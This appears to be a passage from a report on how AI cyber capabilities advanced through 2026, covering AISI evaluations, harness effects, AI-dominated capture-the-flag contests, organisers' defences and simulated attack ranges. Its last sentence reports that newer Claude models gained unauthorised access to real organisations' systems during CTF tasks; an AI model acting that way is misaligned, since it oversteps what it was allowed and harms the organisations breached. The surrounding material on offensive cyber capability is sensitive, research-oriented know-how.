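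The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides evidence from outside the company. It sorts its CTF tasks into four levels of difficulty. On the two hardest, it runs each recent model five times and lets it use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025, so models were only beginning to complete them at the time of the Airbnb contest.

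AISI also rates tasks by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that Sonnet 4.5 could solve 16-minute tasks 80% of the time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview, which came out half a year after Sonnet 4.5, solved every task that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had previously found that the length of tasks that models could solve at this success rate doubled every 4.7 months, which would have brought it to only about 40 minutes by then. The exact speed of the improvement is uncertain, because there were only six tasks of eight hours or more and AISI had timed people on few of them. But the test was nearly too easy to measure what the model could do.

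The closest thing to a rerun comes from RAND, a research organisation. In an earlier study, people with AI assistance struggled with RAND's challenges and almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it solved each in under an hour. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

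Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, did separate them, by running three Claude models in four harnesses on 17 new challenges from a 24-hour university contest. Sonnet 4.5 in the best harness solved 12 and would have come second among the human teams. In the worst harness, the same model solved 3. Opus 4.1, which came out about six weeks after the Airbnb contest, solved between 2 and 10. (*From Assistance to Autonomy* reports the same main findings and is probably another version of this study, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

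A harness could therefore have made a very large difference to a model about as old as the one Anthropic used at Airbnb, and so could human help. When the best harness's developers gave the agent occasional help on the five challenges it had missed, it solved two more, enough for first place. In one case, the agent had used its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a screen on a machine without one, and a person told it to read the code instead.

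### Human contests in 2026

At BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with easy to medium challenges, only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025. In 2026, 16 of the 688 teams did, a number Shapira confirmed from the published standings.

The explanation is based on players' testimony. A player who writes for Include Security says that the top ten teams had fully automated their solving, that most challenges were solved within minutes of release, and that the challenges weren't much easier than before. He came fifth in 2025, playing alone, and thinks he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. Many teams had the same score, so they were ranked by speed.

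The same player remembers seeing ChatGPT open on almost half the screens at the 2025 contest, about two months before Airbnb's. It was good at the easy challenges but couldn't do the hard ones. If Airbnb's invited teams used AI as often, and the rules allowed it, many of the human teams Claude competed against had AI help. Anthropic doesn't mention this possibility, but it makes 39th place harder to interpret as a comparison of Claude with unaided people.

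*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who had competed in internationally ranked teams, dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to the essay, agents could then solve nearly every medium challenge and some hard ones, so a team could let them work for the first hour and then start on whatever was left. Anthropic had recommended a similar division of labour after the Airbnb contest. Macaulay and colleagues place the jump slightly later, in January and February 2026, and say it followed the growth of context windows more closely than the release of any one model. Their explanation is tentative because their evidence is mostly their own play, public discussions and three interviews. If it's right, small context windows may have held back the agents of 2025 more than their results in easy contests suggest.

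AI still couldn't solve some challenges, although reports of its limits go out of date quickly. At the Insomni'hack contest, the top team used AI and solved 27 of 30. According to Macaulay and colleagues, the other three were an eight-gigabyte challenge that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and a task that required players to manipulate the organisers in person. They also list cryptography that needs new mathematics and web flaws that depend on the exact timing of requests. Include Security reported in April 2026 that agents alone couldn't solve most challenges at two of the hardest contests, hxp and DEF CON, although they had apparently solved hxp's cryptography challenges in December.

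Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the jeopardy format "a solved game", though results from the hardest contests don't support that claim. But *The CTF scene is dead* argues that a few elite finals can't save the format, since most people only play the easier online rounds, including the qualifiers for those finals. PlaidCTF, where Claude solved nothing in April 2025, no longer runs, according to the same essay.

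Organisers have tried several defences:

- Supervision. Some national finals banned AI and had staff walk around the room. At a UK final, players worked on locked-down laptops that didn't even allow copying and pasting, and one of them still reached an AI feature through a search page. None of this helps with online qualifiers.
- A separate scoreboard. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they were playing without AI, but offered them no prizes.
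- Detection. The organisers of RITSEC's contest banned about a hundred teams for breaking its AI rules. They asked for written solutions, interviewed top teams and looked for invented flags, which people almost never submit.
- Traps. One contest supplied a flag along with a warning that anyone who submitted it would be banned. People read the warning, and careless agents submitted the flag.
- Physical objects. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), a finalist's account, describes a radio gadget that each player had to reverse-engineer and a Windows kiosk that allowed seven minutes per attempt, with no laptops nearby. The finalist solved three and a half of the five challenges and came tenth out of 50.

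All but the last of these examples come from Macaulay and colleagues. They expect challenges designed to resist AI to work for only a cycle or two, until someone publishes the solutions and models train on them.

The players who gave these accounts miss the old contests, and some may exaggerate, but their accounts are consistent with the BSidesSF standings and the controlled tests. They are good evidence that a 2026 team with agents would have solved well over 15 challenges in a contest like Airbnb's, if its challenges were of ordinary difficulty. They are much weaker evidence of what stopped Claude in 2025, because models, harnesses and players' experience with both improved at the same time.

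### What a contest leaves out

A CTF challenge is usually small. Include Security describes a typical one as a single program or a 200-line encryption scheme, whereas a professional security test can cover millions of lines of code. A real attacker also has to choose a target, get in, move from one machine to the next and avoid being noticed. A challenge normally tests one of these steps, or part of one.

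Chaining steps is hard even for an agent that is good at each of them. If a failure at any step ends an attack, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time.

AISI built a cyber range, or simulated network, called "The Last Ones". Its 32 steps run from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished 6 of 10. Under the simple model above, that is a rise from 96.3% to 98.4% per step, so a small gain in reliability can double the number of complete attacks. This is a simplification, because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. Part of the rise may also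 be luck, since ten attempts is a small sample, but the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range that no model had completed before.

Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, but it averaged only 16 of the 32 steps on AISI's range. In July 2026, AISI found a similar but smaller gap in a leading model that anyone can download. That model performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only like the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Contest skill therefore seems to help with longer attacks, but models acquire it before they acquire the ability to carry out those attacks.

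The ranges are easier than real networks in important ways. The agent starts with network access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't tell whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The most relevant test of the Claude models of 2025 took place before the competition. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried models on simulated networks of about 50 machines, and Anthropic reported in March 2025 that none could succeed alone. With tools the researchers had built for the purpose, Claude and other models could carry out an attack resembling a known large theft of personal data. A newer model might have done better by June, but solving 13 contest challenges quickly is no evidence that it could have run such an attack by itself.

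Finding flaws seems to carry over better. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of known flaws in real open-source software. With 30 attempts per program, at a cost of about $45, it reproduced the flaw in two thirds of the programs. It also found new flaws in more than a third of the projects. Anthropic had trained this model specifically to find flaws in code, though, so the Claude at Airbnb was probably worse at it. Anthropic also said that real problems had consistently been harder than its evaluations.

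Real attacks also provide some evidence. In the same post, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to build a large data-extortion scheme that would once have required a whole team. Claude was a person's tool in that case, which requires much less of the model than acting alone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that newer Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations while working on CTF tasks.
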